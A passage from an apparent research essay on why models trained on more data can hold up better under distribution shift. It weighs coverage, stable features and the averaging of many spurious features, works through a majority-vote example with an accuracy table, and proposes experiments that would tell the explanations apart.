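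Raising $X$ raises $Y$ in all 50 test worlds and in the training data, so a model could get a perfect score by learning to always answer "up". On a separate set of 27 problems with negative effects, the two small models gave the wrong direction 25 and 24 times. Xun then retrained them on worlds with effects in both directions. On new worlds with effects in both directions, the predicted effect averaged 74% of the true one for the model trained on interventions alone, and about zero for the model trained on interventions and observations. A model can therefore learn the direction of an effect from interventions, but including observations in the training data can prevent this.

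All these models trained for the same 20,000 steps, and the larger ones used a lower learning rate. The results are evidence against relying on a bigger model, but they don't show what a larger training set would do.

### Coverage, stable features or many spurious ones

When a model trained on more data does lose less accuracy after a shift, there are at least three possible reasons:

- *Coverage.* The larger training set already contains the conditions of the test, such as cows on beaches or drawings of cows.
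- *Stable features.* The model relies more on the animal's shape, so its accuracy also holds in conditions that nobody photographed.
- *Averaging.* The model uses many spurious features, and a shift that breaks some of them leaves the others intact. Lin and co-authors propose this in *Spurious Feature Diversification*.

Exceptions in the training data are one reason a model comes to rely on stable features, so covering one condition may improve performance in others.

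Coverage best fits the results of the comparison of six web collections. A model that relied more on stable features should do better on most shifts, but each collection helped with particular ones. Shutterstock sells drawings as well as photographs, which may be why models trained on its images did well on sketches. But coverage isn't always enough, because the X-ray models sometimes got worse after training on data from a hospital included in the test.

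Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on YFCC and one on LAION, with equal weight. The combination fell on the line of a single model trained on the mixture, between the lines of the two sources. The same held for an average of six models, one per collection. If the models' spurious features had failed on different images, the average might have risen above the line of the best source. But models trained on different web collections may share many of their spurious features, and a single network could also do this kind of averaging internally.

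A model that averages can look as if it had learned the stable feature. Imagine one that classifies by a majority vote of 11 background cues, each of which independently agrees with the label 90% of the time. A shift reverses some of the cues, so that each of those agrees only 10% of the time:

| Cues reversed | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 8 | 3% |
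| 11 | 0.03% |

A test that reverses three cues would make this model appear robust, even though its predictions don't depend on the animal. A model that relies on a single cue would fall from 90% to 10% accuracy if that cue were reversed. Averaging therefore protects against shifts that affect a few correlations at a time, but not against a shift that reverses most of them together.

Two experiments would distinguish between the explanations. One is to replace every training example that resembles the test condition with an ordinary example, keeping the size of the training set the same, and train again. The other is to keep the object in each test image fixed while reversing more and more of the spurious features around it.

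| If robustness comes from | After removing similar training examples | As more spurious features reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accuracy on that condition falls sharply | Accuracy holds only for combinations like those in the training data |
| Stable features | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy stays level |
| Averaging | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy holds at first, then collapses |

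The experiment has to remove one kind of exception and leave the other kinds in the training set. If someone deletes every picture of an animal on an unusual background, a model that had learned the animal's shape from those pictures may go back to relying on the background, and the result would look like coverage.

For the game-playing models, the second measurement would be a larger version of the braking task. The researchers control the two games they built, so they could create moments when the situation on screen requires one key but past actions and other on-screen cues suggest another. Measuring the share of correct key presses at those moments for each of the five dataset sizes would show whether more data makes the models rely on the right part of the image.
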